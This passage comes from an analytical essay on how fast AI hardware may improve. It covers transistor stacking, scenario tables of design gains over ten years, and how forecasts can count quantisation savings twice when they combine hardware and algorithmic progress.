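Manufacturers therefore plan to stack transistors. In 2026 IBM presented NanoStack, which bonds two wafers so that one type of transistor sits above the other. Peddie reports in *IBM pushes chips below 1 nm* that the technology could put nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip and that IBM expects production to be possible within five years. IBM also reports up to 70% better energy efficiency than its own 2 nm process at the same performance, and 40% denser SRAM.

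If a fingernail-sized chip measures about 150 mm², NanoStack would have about 670 million transistors per square millimetre, 3.2 times Rubin's density. Reaching that by 2031 would mean density growing 26% a year, or doubling every three years. Products usually pack transistors less tightly than a process allows. IBM and its partners still have to align the wafers precisely, remove heat from the lower layer and produce enough working chips at an acceptable cost.

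SRAM matters as much as logic for chips that depend on on-chip memory, such as Groq's. A 40% gain in SRAM density is small compared with the increase in transistor density, so these chips may have to devote a larger share of the die to memory.

Packages can still follow the two-year trend if manufacturers put more dies in each one, at a matching rise in cost and power.

### Hennessy's assessment and a ten-year roadmap

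John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford University, judged in January 2026 that the first decade of specialised chips was near its end and that designers had already made most of the easy gains. Some of these gains came early, such as the reduction in control circuits, which took up 2% of the silicon in Google's second TPU, from 2017, compared with 30% of an Intel processor core. From that TPU to the seventh generation, peak 16-bit throughput rose 50-fold but memory bandwidth only 12-fold. Hennessy concluded that further progress requires designing new algorithms, models and architectures together with better manufacturing technology.

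The figures for instructions and number formats support this judgement. Utilisation and data movement have far more room to improve, but those gains are hardly easy, because they take new packaging, new models or a great deal of tuning.

Chen and colleagues set a more ambitious goal of 1,000-fold better efficiency in AI training and inference within ten years, or about a doubling every year. The group of 30 comes from universities and from companies including NVIDIA, Google, AMD and OpenAI. For the next two to five years, they emphasise low-precision and sparse accelerators, wider HBM, chiplets (packages built from several smaller dies) and better compilers. For years six to ten, they list optical links within and between chips, computing inside memory, dense 3D integration and transistors made from new materials.

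The roadmap's 1,000-fold goal covers more than hardware, and much of the gain is expected to come from smaller models and new algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware price-performance about 1.3-fold. At the threefold rate, algorithms alone would reach 1,000-fold in a little over six years, so the roadmap could meet its target even if chips improved slowly.

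### Three ten-year cases

If transistor counts keep doubling every two years, a yearly doubling of performance needs a 32-fold design gain per decade, or 1.41-fold a year. The three cases below assume total design gains of about 4, 10 and 32, and show one way to reach each:

| Source | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction overhead | 1.1× | 1.15× | 1.19× |
| Number formats | 1.5× | 2× | 2× |
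| Utilisation, through software | 1.6× | 2× | 3× |
| Larger racks | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.8× |
| Memory stacked on logic | 1× | 1.4× | 2.5× |
| Product | 4× | 10× | 32× |

The entries are judgements within the limits described above. In the low case, stacked memory contributes nothing within ten years and only some workloads move to two-bit precision. The high case requires nearly every source to reach its upper limit.

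The total depends as much on transistors and power as on design:

| Design gain over ten years | Transistors double every two years | Transistors grow 62% every two years | Fixed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 128× (1.62× a year) | 45× (1.46×) | 10× (1.26×) |
| 10× | 320× (1.78×) | 112× (1.60×) | 25× (1.38×) |
| 32× | 1,024× (2.00×) | 357× (1.80×) | 80× (1.55×) |

The 62% column assumes that growth continues at the rate seen from Blackwell to Rubin. The last column is for a site that cannot get more electricity. It uses Dally's estimate that better processes tripled performance per watt in twelve years, or about 2.5-fold in ten, and assumes that design gains save energy in proportion. Even the high case then falls well short of doubling every year.

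Multiplying the separate gains probably overstates the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested several improvements to the training of small language models one at a time, including a better optimiser and the move to the Transformer architecture. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because some of them removed the same waste.

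Chip improvements overlap too. Stacked memory, larger racks and some of the software that raises utilisation all reduce the time lost to reading weights. If these improvements overlapped as much as Gundlach's algorithms, separate gains that multiply to 32-fold would yield about 10-fold together, and gains that multiply to 10-fold would yield about 5-fold. The result for algorithms may not carry over to hardware, but it makes a gain of 4- to 10-fold more plausible than 32-fold.

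The 45-fold gain per transistor from the K20X to the H100 does not make the high case much more likely, because designers cannot repeat the move from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic or the introduction of matrix instructions. A source of gain that nobody has yet identified could change the estimate, as matrix instructions would have changed a forecast made in 2012.

### Published forecasts and double counting

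Most published hardware growth rates are lower than the rates in these cases. At 1.3-fold a year, price-performance would improve 14-fold over ten years, and at the 1.36-fold a year of Epoch AI's trend, 16-bit speed would improve 22-fold. Even the low case reaches 128-fold if transistors keep to the two-year trend. These figures are compatible because Epoch AI's trend holds the number format fixed and leaves out utilisation, while price-performance also depends on what manufacturers charge.

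AI developers' use of computing has grown much faster than any of these rates. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If chips improve 1.62- to 2-fold a year, developers must get the remaining 2- to 2.5-fold by using more chips or training for longer. If design gains fell short, keeping up this trend would cost more, and growth in training computing would slow only if developers could not or would not pay.

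Forecasters often multiply hardware progress by algorithmic progress, which can count the same gain twice. Quantisation, the use of shorter number formats, is a clear example. Suppose an operator moves a model from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell Ultra and output triples, in line with the chip's peak rates. A chip analyst could record a threefold hardware gain, because the chip performs three times as many operations per second. Someone who tracks the cost of running models could record a threefold algorithmic gain, because the same answers cost a third as much. Multiplying the two gives a ninefold gain, although the operator's output only tripled.

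The risk depends on how researchers measure algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several methods. One counts the operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. That number halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. This method ignores the bit length of the operations, so it excludes gains from quantisation, and forecasters can safely combine it with a hardware trend that includes shorter number formats.

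The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, because of better hardware, lower margins and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes by using only models with openly available weights, whose sellers have little pricing power, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It attributes the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

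If the hardware prices in that calculation are for a fixed number format, the threefold figure still includes the savings from quantisation. Multiplying it by a chip trend that includes shorter formats would then count those savings twice. Dally attributes a 32-fold gain over twelve years to number formats, or about 1.33-fold a year. At that rate, double counting would make a ten-year forecast about 18 times too high.

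Speculative decoding and mixture-of-experts models are changes to software and models, but they raise the tokens per second that vendors report for their hardware. A forecast that uses tokens per second to measure hardware progress should therefore keep the model and serving method fixed between hardware generations, and count gains from changing either as algorithmic progress.
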